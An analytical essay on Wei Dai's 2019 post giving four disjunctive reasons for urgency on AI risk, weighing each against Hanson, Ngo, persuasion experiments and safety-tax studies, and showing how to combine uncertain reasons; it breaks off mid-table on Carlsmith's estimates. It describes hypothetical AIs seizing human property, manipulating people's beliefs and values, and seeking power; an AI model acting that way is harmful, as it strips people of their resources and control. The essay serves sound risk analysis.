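# Wei Dai's "Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk" and how to judge a disjunctive argument

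## What Wei Dai argued in 2019, and against what

Wei Dai published the short post *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* on the discussion site LessWrong on 15 February 2019. He gave four reasons to work urgently on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what humans value. None of them depends on one AI suddenly taking over the world. Dai was answering the economist Robin Hanson, who held that such a takeover was still the main reason for society to worry about AI.

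Dai is a computer engineer who wrote the Crypto++ cryptography library and proposed b-money, a 1998 design for electronic cash that the Bitcoin white paper cited. He also writes on philosophy and AI, and the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* credits a 2009 post of his with introducing updateless decision theory, a theory of rational choice.

### Disjunctive and conjunctive arguments

A disjunctive argument gives several reasons for a conclusion, any one of which is enough to support it. Suppose a driver has squealing brakes, a warning light on the dashboard and an inspection due on Friday. Any of these justifies a trip to the garage, so the driver still has reason to go even if the warning light turns out to be a faulty sensor.

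A conjunctive argument succeeds only if all its premises are true. For example, travellers will catch the 6:40 connection only if their first train arrives on time, the second platform is close by and the second train is running.

So a critic can defeat a conjunctive argument by refuting a single premise, but has to answer every reason in a disjunctive one. However, each of those reasons is usually a small conjunctive argument with premises that can fail, which matters a good deal for Dai's post.

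A year before Dai, Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, had applied the word "disjunctive" to the range of ways AI could lead to catastrophe.

### Foom, and why so much hung on it for Hanson

"Foom" is the nickname for a local intelligence explosion, in which one small AI project quickly outgrows the rest of the world and takes it over. Hanson had debated the idea with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI risk, and thought it much less likely than Yudkowsky did. Years later, in August 2017, he described the scenario in some detail on his blog.

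The scenario starts with a single AI system and a small supporting team, whose resources and abilities are tiny on a global scale. The team finds a big innovation in the system's architecture, and performance jumps. The improved system helps the team find several related innovations, which improve it further. (Hanson also allowed that the system might instead cross some natural threshold or hit an economy of scale, so that a somewhat larger system has abilities far out of proportion to its size.) Other AI teams improve much less in the meantime. Eventually this one system is better than the rest of the world combined at some key task, perhaps stealing resources or innovation itself. It then takes over. The whole sequence lasts between hours and months.

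Hanson stressed that this view requires believing that a team that starts out small could beat everyone else combined, including rival AI teams, at improving its own abilities. Someone could expect machines far smarter than humans, expect them soon, and expect a world full of smart machines to grow much faster than ours does, without believing that.

Hanson cared about that extra claim because of an analogy with organizations. Firms, cities and nations are more powerful than most individuals, and in Hanson's view smarter too, yet they stay largely under control. The people who run them have good reason to control them, since otherwise they would lose their investment and face liability and retaliation. Everyone else relies on law, competition, social norms and politics. Hanson saw no obvious reason why these mechanisms should stop working for organizations that use AI, and he thought people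 understood future AI systems too poorly to do much useful work on them in advance. Foom is the exception because if one system can outgrow the rest of the world within months, the rest of the world can't control it. Safety then depends on whether the system had a safe design at the start, so somebody has to work on that design ahead of time.

He concluded from this that anyone who thinks foom is unlikely may have to consider current work on AI risk far less valuable to society. His claim was about society at large, and he agreed that the people building a given AI should worry about controlling it.

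Hanson recognized one other motive, the wish to keep all future generations, biological or artificial, under the tight control of the present one, but he had little sympathy for it. Every generation so far has slowly lost control of the world to its successors, often after saving enough for a comfortable retirement, and he thought preventing this would be very hard and not obviously worth doing.

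On 4 August 2017 he ran a Twitter poll asking why AI risk is a priority now, if it is. The three options were foom, in which one AI takes over the world; value drift, in which the default future has bad values; and collapse, in which property rights fail. Dai's four reasons include more developed versions of two of these.

### Eighteen months in a drafts folder

Dai wrote his reply that same month but didn't post it. He later said that he wasn't sure why, and that he may have wanted to add more reasons, details or citations. *How Lumpy AI Services?* (Hanson, 2019), dated 14 February 2019, prompted him to publish. He posted the reply unchanged the next day, with an apology to anyone who had come up with some of the arguments earlier.

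In the new piece, Hanson repeated his view that a sudden local foom is unlikely because innovation is rarely lumpy enough to give a single team one huge advance. He then discussed a book-length report by Eric Drexler, who had made the related argument that powerful AI is safer when many separate services supply it, often from separate firms, and each service's job is too narrow to give it any reason to take over the world. Hanson compared the fear of one giant AI with the old Marxist prediction that capitalism would end in a few monstrous firms.

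Dai could accept Hanson's point about innovation without weakening his own argument much, because his four reasons are meant for a world in which many AIs improve together and none pulls far ahead. It is less clear that he could accept all of Drexler's argument. An AI that only supplies translations on request doesn't own or want anything, and most of Dai's reasons are about AIs that at least act as if they did.

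### The four reasons

The list is a little over two hundred words long. Dai mostly asserted the mechanisms without arguing for them at length, so the account below fills in some of the steps.

**Property rights may not hold.** Hanson's relaxed view of the future depends on humans keeping what they own, so that they can live off their savings in an economy run by machines, much as retired people live off theirs now. Dai replied that property rights are unlikely to survive a large gap in capability between humans and AIs. Ownership lasts as long as someone can enforce it or the strong find it worthwhile to respect it, and neither condition can be relied on when AIs are vastly more capable than humans. This applies even if no single AI is in front, because a thousand AIs of roughly equal ability could respect one another's property and still disregard ours. Dai therefore thought that the urgency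 is not much lower if the intelligence explosion is global rather than local.

**Aligned AIs may never catch up.** Dai's second reason concerns the alignment tax, or alignment cost, which is the extra money, time or lost capability that making an AI aligned requires. A designer who wants an AI to have the right values, and strong controls against those values drifting, has fewer designs to choose from than one who only wants it to work. Dai expected the resulting tax to be very large, both when people design the system and every time it runs. If the first human-level AIs deployed are not aligned, aligned ones will enter a competitive market late and at a disadvantage, and it is hard to see how they could recover. Alignment work would therefore have to be finished before the first deployment, however gradual AI progress is up to that point.

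The size of the handicap depends on what "aligned" means. One commenter under the post pointed out that developers will want some control over their product anyway, since a completely uncontrollable AI is useless. Dai had full value alignment in mind, which the same commenter said is different and probably much harder.

**AIs' share of the economy may grow quickly by human standards.** Here Dai conceded the point about property. Even if nobody steals anything, AIs' control of the economy will grow over time, and growth that is slow for a machine may be quick for a person. As an invented example, suppose AIs control 1% of all wealth and double it every year, while the wealth under human control doubles every fifteen years. After ten years AIs control about 87% of the total, and after fifteen years humans control only about 0.6%, although they are twice as rich as when they started. Dai worried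 about how the rest would be used. If nobody has solved value alignment by then, only a very small share of the universe will be used according to human values. Someone who shares Hanson's attitude to generational change may not mind this, so the reason depends on a value judgment as well as a forecast.

Dai's last reason is that secure property rights may not protect a person's mind. He argued that by the time human-level AIs exist and everyone can see that value alignment is difficult, superintelligent AIs may be close behind. Without breaking any law, they could probably find ways to bend people's beliefs and values to their own benefit, through highly effective propaganda, cults or philosophical arguments. People would still legally own their property but would use it for the AI's benefit. Without an equally capable AI that shared his values to protect him, Dai wrote, "I don't know how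 I would secure my mind."

Dai's list gives reasons to doubt the institutions that Hanson trusted to keep AI in check. Law doesn't help if it fails to bind the stronger party, and competition does harm if it selects against aligned systems. Norms and politics depend on human opinion, which Dai feared a superintelligence could change.

### What Dai left out

He attached no probability to any of the reasons and indicated how likely they were only through his hedges, which are firmer at the top of the list than further down. Near the top, property rights are "likely" to fail and the alignment constraint "appears likely" to be very costly. Further down, the growth of AI control "may" be quick by human standards and superintelligence "may" follow soon.

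Dai also didn't claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches humans across most mental tasks, was near. Hanson, who thought AGI wasn't remotely close, asked in the comments for the best argument that it was coming soon enough to justify a lot of effort. Dai answered that he didn't know of a really good argument that it would arrive in the next few decades. As far as he could tell, most people were relying on intuition and on surveys of AI researchers.

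He gave his own case for starting early only in that exchange. The safest approaches to alignment seemed to him to require solving several hard philosophical problems, which might take a century or more even if work began at once, so waiting for a clear ten-year warning would be pretty hopeless. This argument isn't one of the four reasons, though it is arguably the most direct case for urgency he made on the page.

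The list also omits the difficulty of getting companies or governments to coordinate. Five weeks later, Dai and Kokotajlo (2019) addressed both omissions in *The main sources of AI risk?*, a much longer list that included too little time and too few resources for safety work and stressed the need for global coordination.

In the comments, Dai also objected that some people who doubted foom, such as the researcher Paul Christiano, still thought alignment urgent. Hanson replied that by the "main reason" he had meant the best argument, not people's motives. Dai said this had not been clear, given that the 2017 piece included a poll on motives. If Hanson's claim was about the best argument, Dai needs good reasons for urgency to refute it, and examples of worried people who doubt foom are not enough.

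### The move away from sudden jumps

Richard Ngo was also separating the arguments for AI safety at about the same time. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (January 2019), he wrote that he had been surprised by the variety of reasons people at a conference on beneficial AGI gave for their concern. He counted at least six serious arguments. A person could believe any one of them without the others, though he admitted that they overlapped a good deal.

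The fullest account of the change is Tom Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), which he wrote that February at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and published in May. Adamczewski started from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and found that its argument relies at several separate steps on a discontinuity, a sharp jump in the capabilities of one AI system. In the book's argument, the jump lets a single system gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, prevents people from solving alignment by trial and error, and explains why an AI might behave well while weak and then turn on its makers once it is strong. Without the jump, all of these claims need a new defence.

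Adamczewski then described two newer families of argument. Christiano and Katja Grace still saw alignment as the source of the danger but did not assume a sudden jump in AI capabilities. They argued that if people deploy advanced AIs widely before solving alignment, human values will gradually lose influence. Others focused instead on misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes human values.

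Dai's four reasons mostly fit with Christiano's and Grace's arguments. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, explained the underlying change in a comment on Adamczewski's essay. He wrote that one AI's ability to take over depends on its lead over the next-best AI, while the risk of human values losing out depends on the gap between AIs and humans. Dai's point about property rights is an example of the risk from that gap. Dai dropped the idea that the intelligence explosion is local but kept the idea that it may be fast, so he gave up less than the label "no sudden jump" suggests. His reason about persuasion relies on superintelligence arriving soon after human-level AI.

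The word "shift" may also overstate the change. Dai had his draft in August 2017, so at least some of the thinking published in 2019 was older. One reader of Adamczewski's essay suggested that people with other worries had been around for years and that the community had widened to include them. Another doubted that the earlier camp had ever thought a jump probable. This reader's impression was that many of its members put the chance well below half but prepared for a jump anyway because the stakes were so high. This is a problem for Hanson, because someone who reasons this way can accept a fairly low estimate of foom and still want the work done now.

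Adamczewski's main complaint about the newer arguments was that their proponents had generally developed them in less detail than Bostrom had developed his. Dai's list is an extreme case, with only a sentence or two for most of its reasons.

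## Testing each of the four reasons on its own

The first test of a disjunctive argument is whether any of its reasons would persuade someone who rejected all the others. Ngo put a version of this test to Dai in 2020, about a later and longer list of risks, when he asked how hard Dai had tried to imagine each argument in a world where the others had turned out false.

Testing Dai's reasons this way means first writing out the premises he left unstated. If a reason depends on five independent premises and each is 80% likely, the reason has about a 33% chance of holding.

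### Property rights

For human property to fail in the way Dai feared, AIs must become far more capable than people and must want something that human property keeps them from getting. There must also be no person or other machine both able and willing to stop them, and the AIs must gain more than they lose by taking the property.

Hanson uses his comparison with organizations mainly to attack the last two premises. Small organizations survive alongside giant ones, and outsiders have some control over the giants through elections, boards of directors and voting shares. If an organization goes rogue, its victims can sue it or stop dealing with it, and political coalitions can shut it out. Hanson granted that wars, revolutions and theft still happen. His comparison with retirement dates from 2009, when he likened choosing what future robots should be like to choosing a country to retire to.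 Retirees have few skills to offer, so they need the locals to respect the law, ideally the same law that the locals rely on among themselves.

The comparison is flawed because organizations consist of people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well largely because they can't function without human labour and cooperation. A government that wants to rob its pensioners needs officials and police officers to go along with it, while a society of AIs would not need human cooperation to do the same.

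A commenter under the post *On Owning Galaxies* thought AIs would have reasons of their own to leave human property alone, and appealed to a model by the biologist John Maynard Smith. In the model, two animals meet over a prize worth V, and the loser of a fight suffers harm C. "Hawks" always fight. Other animals fight for what they already hold and back away from what someone else holds. If every animal follows this second strategy, each gets V/2 on average. A Hawk that joins them takes the prize unopposed half the time. The other half, it meets an owner who fights back, and it gets (V − C)/2 on average. Its overall average is (3V − C)/4, which is less than V/2 only if C is greater than V. Respect for ownership is therefore stable when the harm from losing a fight is greater than the value of the prize.

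That result assumes evenly matched opponents. An AI that vastly outmatched a human would nearly always win and would lose almost nothing, so something else has to deter it. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi suggested a deterrent using the example of Alaska, where the property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it and would win any war over it. Assadi thought the main reason they don't is that everyone would then wonder who was next and stop investing. If AIs own property under the same legal system as humans, they have the same reason to hold back. He also cited the Soviet policy of "war communism". By his figures, industrial output fell by 80% under that policy, though a civil war was going on at the time.

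Daniel Filan, interviewing Guive Assadi for AXRP's *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), objected that AIs could take property only from people who produce nothing. The distinction is obvious enough that every productive AI would still feel safe. Assadi replied that a productive AI may expect newer models to make it obsolete, and if it hopes to live off its savings, it won't want a norm that those who produce nothing lose everything. His reply works only if AIs can't simply upgrade themselves, and Filan thought upgrading would be much easier for AIs than for people.

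*On Owning Galaxies* takes the opposite side from the commenter, suggesting that AIs might honour only one another's claims and ignore ours much as people ignore the marks dogs leave on trees. Assadi thought AIs were unlikely to exclude humans in this way if many kinds of AI develop gradually and work in mixed organizations with humans. He conceded that expropriation plausibly benefited the settlers in colonial Tasmania, who took everything from a people with whom they shared no legal system. He guessed that AIs are more likely to do the same if a powerful and separate society of them appears suddenly.

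His defence of human property is also a proposal for legal reform. Current law doesn't let AIs own anything, and Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argued in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that this traps humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side's best move is to disable or destroy the other, no matter what the other does.

Economists' forecasts can't be evidence that property will survive, because they assume that it will. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, predicted that full automation would make inequality among people grow without end, until the heirs of the most patient AI investors controlled all the galaxies. A reply, *Dos Capital*, pointed out that this assumes humans remain the main owners of capital, keep control of their decisions and can enforce their claims at any scale. Kulveit (2026), in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, made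 the same complaint about most economic models of a world with AGI.

Dai's first reason is plausible, but it rests on argument and historical analogy, and it is much stronger for a sudden transition than for a slow one.

### The cost of alignment

Dai's second reason holds only if the first human-level AIs lack value alignment, alignment is expensive, and an early lead lasts. It also requires that customers and governments not offset the advantage of unaligned systems, for instance by refusing to buy or license them.

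How much alignment slows an AI's growth matters a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that aligned and unaligned AIs start with equal resources and the unaligned ones double theirs every year. If the aligned ones grow by 90% a year, they still hold about a quarter of the total after twenty years. If they grow by 50% a year, they hold about 0.3%.

The commenter who separated basic controllability from full value alignment called them the easy and the hard control problem. Every developer has to solve the easy problem to have a product at all, so solving it puts no particular developer at a disadvantage. Only the extra burden of solving the hard problem supports Dai's argument.

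Buyers pay for good behaviour they can observe, but they have much less reason to pay for values that would only make a difference in situations no customer has met yet. This weakens a further argument an optimist could make, that alignment recovers its own cost because a coding assistant that cheats on its tests is worth less to the buyer.

Researchers have measured one part of the disadvantage of making AI safer, usually under the name "safety tax". *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training, or zero if performance stays level or improves. A model that drops from 70% to 66% on a reasoning test has a safety tax of four percentage points.

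Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, looked for this drop in models trained to reason step by step. Safety training made the models less likely to comply with harmful requests, but it lowered their accuracy across three reasoning benchmarks. Training on direct refusals made the models safer than training on examples that reason about safety, but it also lowered accuracy more. The trade-off seemed unavoidable to Huang and colleagues, at least when developers do the reasoning training first and the safety training afterwards. They also found that the reasoning training had itself weakened safety, so a developer who keeps improving a model may have to accept this loss of accuracy more than once.

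Others have since tried to reduce the loss of reasoning ability from safety training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several attempts, including one that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning while safety training changes the rest. It also cites a finding that safety examples with shorter chains of reasoning give a better trade-off between safety and reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$*, from November 2026, proposes training on examples of moderate difficulty with rewards that can be checked automatically. The size of the loss clearly isn't fixed, but people were still proposing ways to avoid it twenty months after *Safety Tax*.

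Developers can also give up capability by leaving things out of training. If a lab removes material about cyberattacks from a model's training data and the model then does worse on a hacking test, only part of the drop is an unwanted loss, because the lab wanted the model to lose some of that ability. Removing dangerous knowledge limits misuse, but it isn't value alignment because it doesn't give the model any particular values.

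The safety-tax experiments have the same limit, because they test whether a model refuses harmful requests. A model can refuse to explain how to build a bomb and still have aims that its makers would hate. The evidence shows that a limited kind of safety reduces a model's performance, but nobody can yet estimate the tradeoff for full value alignment, so Dai's "very costly" remains a guess.

### AIs' share of the economy

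In his third reason, Dai assumes that property rights hold, so AIs have to gain their share of wealth lawfully. For the reason to hold, AIs, or organizations they effectively run, must control wealth that grows faster than the wealth people control. People must also fail to keep up by either investing in the same things or taxing them. Finally, a small human share must be bad even if everyone is comfortable.

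Kulveit and colleagues described much of the mechanism that Dai left out. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and labour has received around 60% of GDP for over a century. People can buy things mainly because they earn wages, and firms make what people will buy. If AIs replace human workers, most households lose the income that lets them influence what the economy produces.

Competition pushes firms to hand work and decisions over to AI, even if nobody wants the result. A company that insists on close human oversight decides more slowly than its rivals. Firms can copy an AI worker for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. People who expect machines to take over a profession stop training for it, which speeds up the replacement.

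The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment, and Dai's reason requires only the relative kind. Under relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today while the economy increasingly serves ends other than theirs. Under absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities.

But people could lose their wages without losing control, because when machines replace workers, the income goes to the machines' owners, who at present are people. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argues that ownership won't protect human control, using the history of Europe's landed aristocracy. Aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution owning most of the capital and controlling politics, but within one or two centuries they had lost their dominance, in many countries peacefully. Factories and railways replaced land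 as the most important capital. Even a prudent landowner couldn't buy a share of every new business, just as an index fund today misses most startups. Founders also kept much of the value they created, because investors couldn't tell in advance what a new business would be worth.

A reader objected that the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich on average. That supports Hanson's picture of a comfortable retirement, but it does little to address Dai's concern about what most of the universe's resources are used for. A better objection, from another commenter, is that if aligned AIs are as capable as any others, human owners will have loyal agents who understand the new economy well, so the owners could probably keep most of the capital.

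Dai also thought the shift might be quick by human standards. Its speed depends mostly on the difference between AIs' returns and people's. Suppose AIs start with 1% of all wealth and reinvest everything, while people spend 3% of their wealth each year. If both earn the same return, AIs need about 150 years to own half of all wealth. If AIs earn 30% a year and people earn 20%, they need about 42 years. People could narrow the difference in returns by owning shares in whatever AIs build, so it matters a lot that investing in everything new is difficult.

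Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticized *Gradual Disempowerment* for leaving out resistance. In the paper's scenario, every feedback loop makes things worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people have often changed the course of a technology by organizing against it. Jedlička still didn't conclude that the future is safe, because he expected the mere anticipation of very advanced AI to provoke social conflict, which could itself be abrupt and disruptive.

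Kulveit and colleagues partly explain how resistance could fail once AI has displaced most workers. Firms that profit from replacing people can spend those profits on influencing policy and public opinion, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies has less need to listen to its citizens. This explanation is less convincing for the years before most workers are displaced, when voters still have leverage and can see their jobs disappearing.

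Redistribution wouldn't necessarily help either. Epoch AI's *Controlling the Capital after AGI* distinguishes proposals for sharing wealth after AGI mainly by who controls the capital. A monthly payment could keep a person comfortable without giving them any say over what the economy builds.

Dai's third reason has the best-developed mechanism of the four, but it supports the step from human owners to AI control with a historical parallel rather than direct measurements.

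### Bending people's beliefs

This reason of Dai's holds only if superintelligence arrives soon after human-level AI and has something to gain from changing human minds. The superintelligence must also be able to change people's values, which is harder than changing their opinions. And whatever protects people now, including other people and rival AIs, must fail.

Ngo doubted the last of these in his 2020 exchange with Dai. Dai had suggested that human values might break down under unusual inputs, as machine-learning systems do when someone alters an image slightly to fool them. Ngo replied that people are much smarter than those systems, and that there are many of us to keep each other in check. He took deliberate manipulation more seriously because it resembles problems we already have, but thought it would take a lot more work to make a plausible case that it threatens humanity's future.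 He also questioned how a manipulator would check whether it had really changed someone's values.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how far current AI can move opinions. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with statements on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

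The most persuasive model reported, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by nearly 12 points. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect in the first experiment remained, or about four points, which is a lot for a nine-minute chat about politics.

Some other results count against the idea that an AI would persuade people by finding each person's weak spot. Giving the model information about the user added less than half a point on average. The best strategy was to supply plenty of facts and evidence, and GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to do this. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

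Bigger models were only moderately more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.6 points, so getting from 12 points to 30 by scale alone would take more than eleven such increases. That extrapolation deserves little weight, because it is based on models available in 2025 and a superintelligence might find methods that none of them had. Training aimed at persuasion may also matter more than size. Hackenburg and colleagues built a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, and used it to choose among at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small open model from about six points to nine, matching that of a far larger commercial model.

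That result partly answers Ngo's question about checking. A developer can optimize for changing people's stated opinions because those are easy to measure. Values are harder to measure, because a person can give a different survey answer without living any differently.

The experiments can't test Ngo's main point, since they measured people one at a time, with no friend or rival AI arguing back. Mutual checking works best when people get their ideas from different places, so it would work less well if a few AI systems advised nearly everyone. Kulveit and colleagues worried about a future in which AIs shape most of people's understanding of the world, and pointed out that societies take time to learn to resist new kinds of manipulation. But competing AIs could push people in opposite directions or warn them about each other.

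Dai feared a lasting change in what people want, strong enough that they would use their own property for an AI's benefit. A four-point shift on a policy question a month later falls far short of that. Of his four reasons, this one has the best experimental evidence for its first step but the least for its conclusion.

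## Adding the reasons up

How strong a case several uncertain reasons make together depends on how they are connected, as well as on how likely each one is.

When a conclusion depends on every premise being true, the probabilities multiply. Suppose a traveller's first train has a 90% chance of arriving on time, and the second has an 80% chance of running if the first is on time. The traveller then has a 72% chance of making the connection. The 80% has to be the chance *given that* the first train was on time, because a storm that delays one train may well cancel the other.

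When any one reason is enough, the argument fails only if every reason fails. If the reasons are independent, the chance that at least one holds is 1 minus the product of their chances of failing.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of Dai's four reasons has a 20% chance of holding. If they are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, so the chance that at least one holds is about 59%. If either all four hold or none do, that chance is only 20%, the same as for a single reason.

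A more realistic case lies between these. Suppose all four reasons need the same premise, which has a 40% chance of being true, and if it is true, each reason independently has a 50% chance of holding. Each reason still has a 20% chance overall. But given the premise, the chance that all four fail is 1 in 16, so at least one holds with probability 0.4 × 15/16, or 37.5%.

Two people could therefore agree about every reason and still reach totals that differ by a factor of three. Extra reasons also add much less to the total when they share a premise. Ten independent reasons at 20% each would give 89%, while ten that share the 40% premise can't exceed 40%.

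EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains how each model limits the probability of a disaster. In a conjunctive model, the disaster needs every condition, so it is at most as likely as the least likely condition. In a disjunctive model, any one condition is enough, so the disaster is at least as likely as the most likely one. Both models are simplifications, since a disaster might happen if A and B are both true, or if C is. Dai's argument has this mixed form.

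### Fallbacks with a shared premise

Dai worded his reasons in *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* as fallbacks. The growth of AIs' economic share is a problem "even if property rights hold up", and the threat to people's minds remains even if their property is technically secure. So a reader should first estimate how likely human property rights are to fail, then how likely the economic problem is if AIs turn out to respect human property, and continue down the list in the same way.

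Supposing that the earlier reasons fail can change the estimates for the later ones a lot. If AIs far more capable than people leave human property alone, perhaps they depend on the same legal system as humans, in which case their share of the economy could still grow quickly. Or perhaps they care about people more than Dai expected, in which case their propaganda isn't much of a threat either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the property reason has a 20% chance and the other three have 15%, 10% and 10%, each judged on the supposition that the earlier ones fail. The total is then 45% instead of 59%.

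All four reasons also assume that people deploy very capable AIs without value alignment. AIs that shared human values would have no reason to take people's property or corrupt their beliefs, and a growing AI share of the economy would still serve human ends. Someone who expects alignment to be easy can therefore reject all four reasons. Because the reasons share this assumption, a reader's probability that at least one of them holds should be no higher than their probability that the assumption is true.

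It seems more accurate to read Dai's four reasons as three possible harms (lost property, a shrinking human share and manipulated minds) and one obstacle to repairing any of them. The obstacle is the competitive disadvantage of aligned AIs, which explains why unaligned AIs would stay ahead once they were in use. The worry about manipulated minds depends on it directly, because Dai feared having no equally capable aligned AI to protect him, and he would have one if aligned AIs could catch up.

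Dai's longer list, *The main sources of AI risk?*, also has this kind of overlap. He and Kokotajlo note that it "isn't fully disjunctive", because some items are causes or subcategories of others. Dai mostly gave a source of risk its own number if it seemed important to draw attention to it. For example, the loss of property rights and the gradual loss of human influence are separate items, even though the list gives both the same cause, that humans and human-aligned AIs aren't competitive enough. Dai suggested turning the list into a graph once it was complete. Kokotajlo, who had taken over its upkeep, later thought of a gigantic Venn diagram.

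Overlap helps anyone trying to reduce the risk. A commenter argued that the best way to prepare for dangers nobody has thought of is to look for simple measures that remove several known ones at once.

A list can avoid overlaps. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts ways that AI could kill nearly everyone into five categories: unintended, or intended by a state, another institution, an individual or an AI. If each possible catastrophe belongs to exactly one category, the probabilities of the categories can be added. Dai's reasons can hold at the same time, so adding 20% four times to get 80% would be a mistake.

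### Ngo's challenge

In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo (2020) discussed AGIs that work as a large population instead of as a single system. Commenting on the post that May, Dai said that arguments for AI risk were highly disjunctive, so being less inclined to pursue its own goals didn't by itself make an AGI safer.

Ngo thought Dai was giving too much credit to arguments that hardly anyone had examined. He thought almost all arguments are bad, especially those about the future, because they require new concepts. In his view, an argument should be given even a moderate probability only after people have worked hard to examine its assumptions and the ways it might fail. Most of the items on Dai's longer list didn't have even one blog post that attempted this. Ngo suspected a halo effect, in which a few well-explored arguments make the neglected ones beside them look more credible than they would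 alone.

This was why Ngo asked Dai to imagine each argument with the others false, and whether the arguments would still be compelling if Yudkowsky was wrong about intelligence explosions and Christiano was wrong about AIs that seek influence. Ngo anticipated that Dai might say the arguments supported each other through common premises, but in that case they weren't highly disjunctive.

Dai replied that he thought he had done this. If Christiano was wrong, presumably someone had built an "intent-aligned" AGI, one that tries to do what its operators want, and Dai had written many of his arguments with that case in mind. Ngo accepted this and withdrew the question.

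The reply works better for the long list than for the four reasons in the original post. The long list includes philosophical mistakes and human-controlled AIs that end up with the wrong values, and neither requires a disobedient AI. An intent-aligned AI wouldn't take its operators' property or build up wealth against their wishes, so intent alignment would make most of the four reasons much weaker.

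Ngo still wanted fuller arguments, ideally in a paper or a series of posts. He thought Dai was claiming that even intent-aligned AI would be more dangerous than anything before it, and he found that incredibly bold. Dai didn't, because humanity's ability to damage itself has tended to grow with its power, and superhuman AI would be more powerful than anything the world has seen. He compared Ngo to someone before the nuclear era who worried only about bombs that might ignite the atmosphere, because nobody had developed any other argument for concern well enough.

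Dai offered to amend his posts as readers raised objections, since he was too easily distracted to write long papers. Ngo doubted this would work, because Dai would fix only the flaws that Ngo happened to spot. Ngo also thought that a list of thirty items suggested low average quality.

Ngo was right that a long list can't make up for missing arguments, but an argument isn't false just because it has been neglected. Much of Dai's confidence seems to have come from a more general belief that making something smarter than humans is dangerous unless people know exactly what they are doing. That belief may well be reasonable, but it is one argument, and a reader who already accepts it should be careful not to count it again for every item on the list.

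### Does the number of arguments matter?

Ngo had raised a related problem in January 2019, in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*. A claim normally becomes more likely as more arguments support it, but weak arguments are easy to make up, and one strong argument can outweigh all of them. He thought the growing number of arguments for AI safety was weak evidence against their quality. If a field keeps its conclusion while its reasons change, its members may have settled on the conclusion first. The problem was worse because people were unclear about which assumptions the arguments shared.

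He also gave a counterexample, which he credited to the researcher Beth Barnes. Before nuclear weapons existed, people could have worried that they would be used deliberately, go off by accident, cause a far larger chain reaction than expected, or destabilise politics. Members of an anti-nuclear movement in the 1930s might have disagreed about which of these mattered, but their overall concern would still have been reasonable. The larger chain reaction never happened, but that didn't make deliberate use less dangerous.

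Dai thought the complaint about changing reasons was unfair to the people who started the field. He and others had worried early on that competition among many AIs might lead to unavoidably bad outcomes, which was partly why they were interested in a single dominant AI. Ngo explained that he meant the field as a whole. Newcomers might have brought new reasons, older members might have changed their minds, or people might only have changed their emphasis. He counted the first two as weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. Dai answered that some such change is normal even in an important field. They roughly agreed that someone who finds more of it than they had assumed should become a little less confident.

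Ngo later came to see his points about AIs that maximize the wrong goal, the difficulty of giving an AI the intended goal, and economic competition between aligned and unaligned AIs as parts of one "second species" argument. The argument is that humans control the world because of their intelligence, so entities much more intelligent than humans will probably end up in control unless people find a reliable way to prevent it. He also stopped treating the unreliability of human values as an AI safety problem.

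That leaves about three of the original six arguments: the second-species argument, misuse, and a general claim that AGI will have a large impact worth trying to direct. At 20% each, six independent arguments would give a total of 74%, and three would give 49%. The total would fall by a third without any change in the facts about AI, which is a good reason to distrust totals that depend on how someone has divided up a list.

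### One risk described in two ways

Whether a risk looks conjunctive or disjunctive depends partly on which outcome a person describes. A commenter on *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* called the choice a false dichotomy, because anyone can rewrite such a claim in either form. For example, if catastrophe requires both A and B, it is avoided if A or B doesn't happen.

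In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) described catastrophe as a chain of six premises and estimated the chance of each by 2070, given all the earlier ones.

| Premise | Chance, given the earlier premises | Chance that all hold so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build capable AIs that plan and understand power, at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
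| Building them so that they don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

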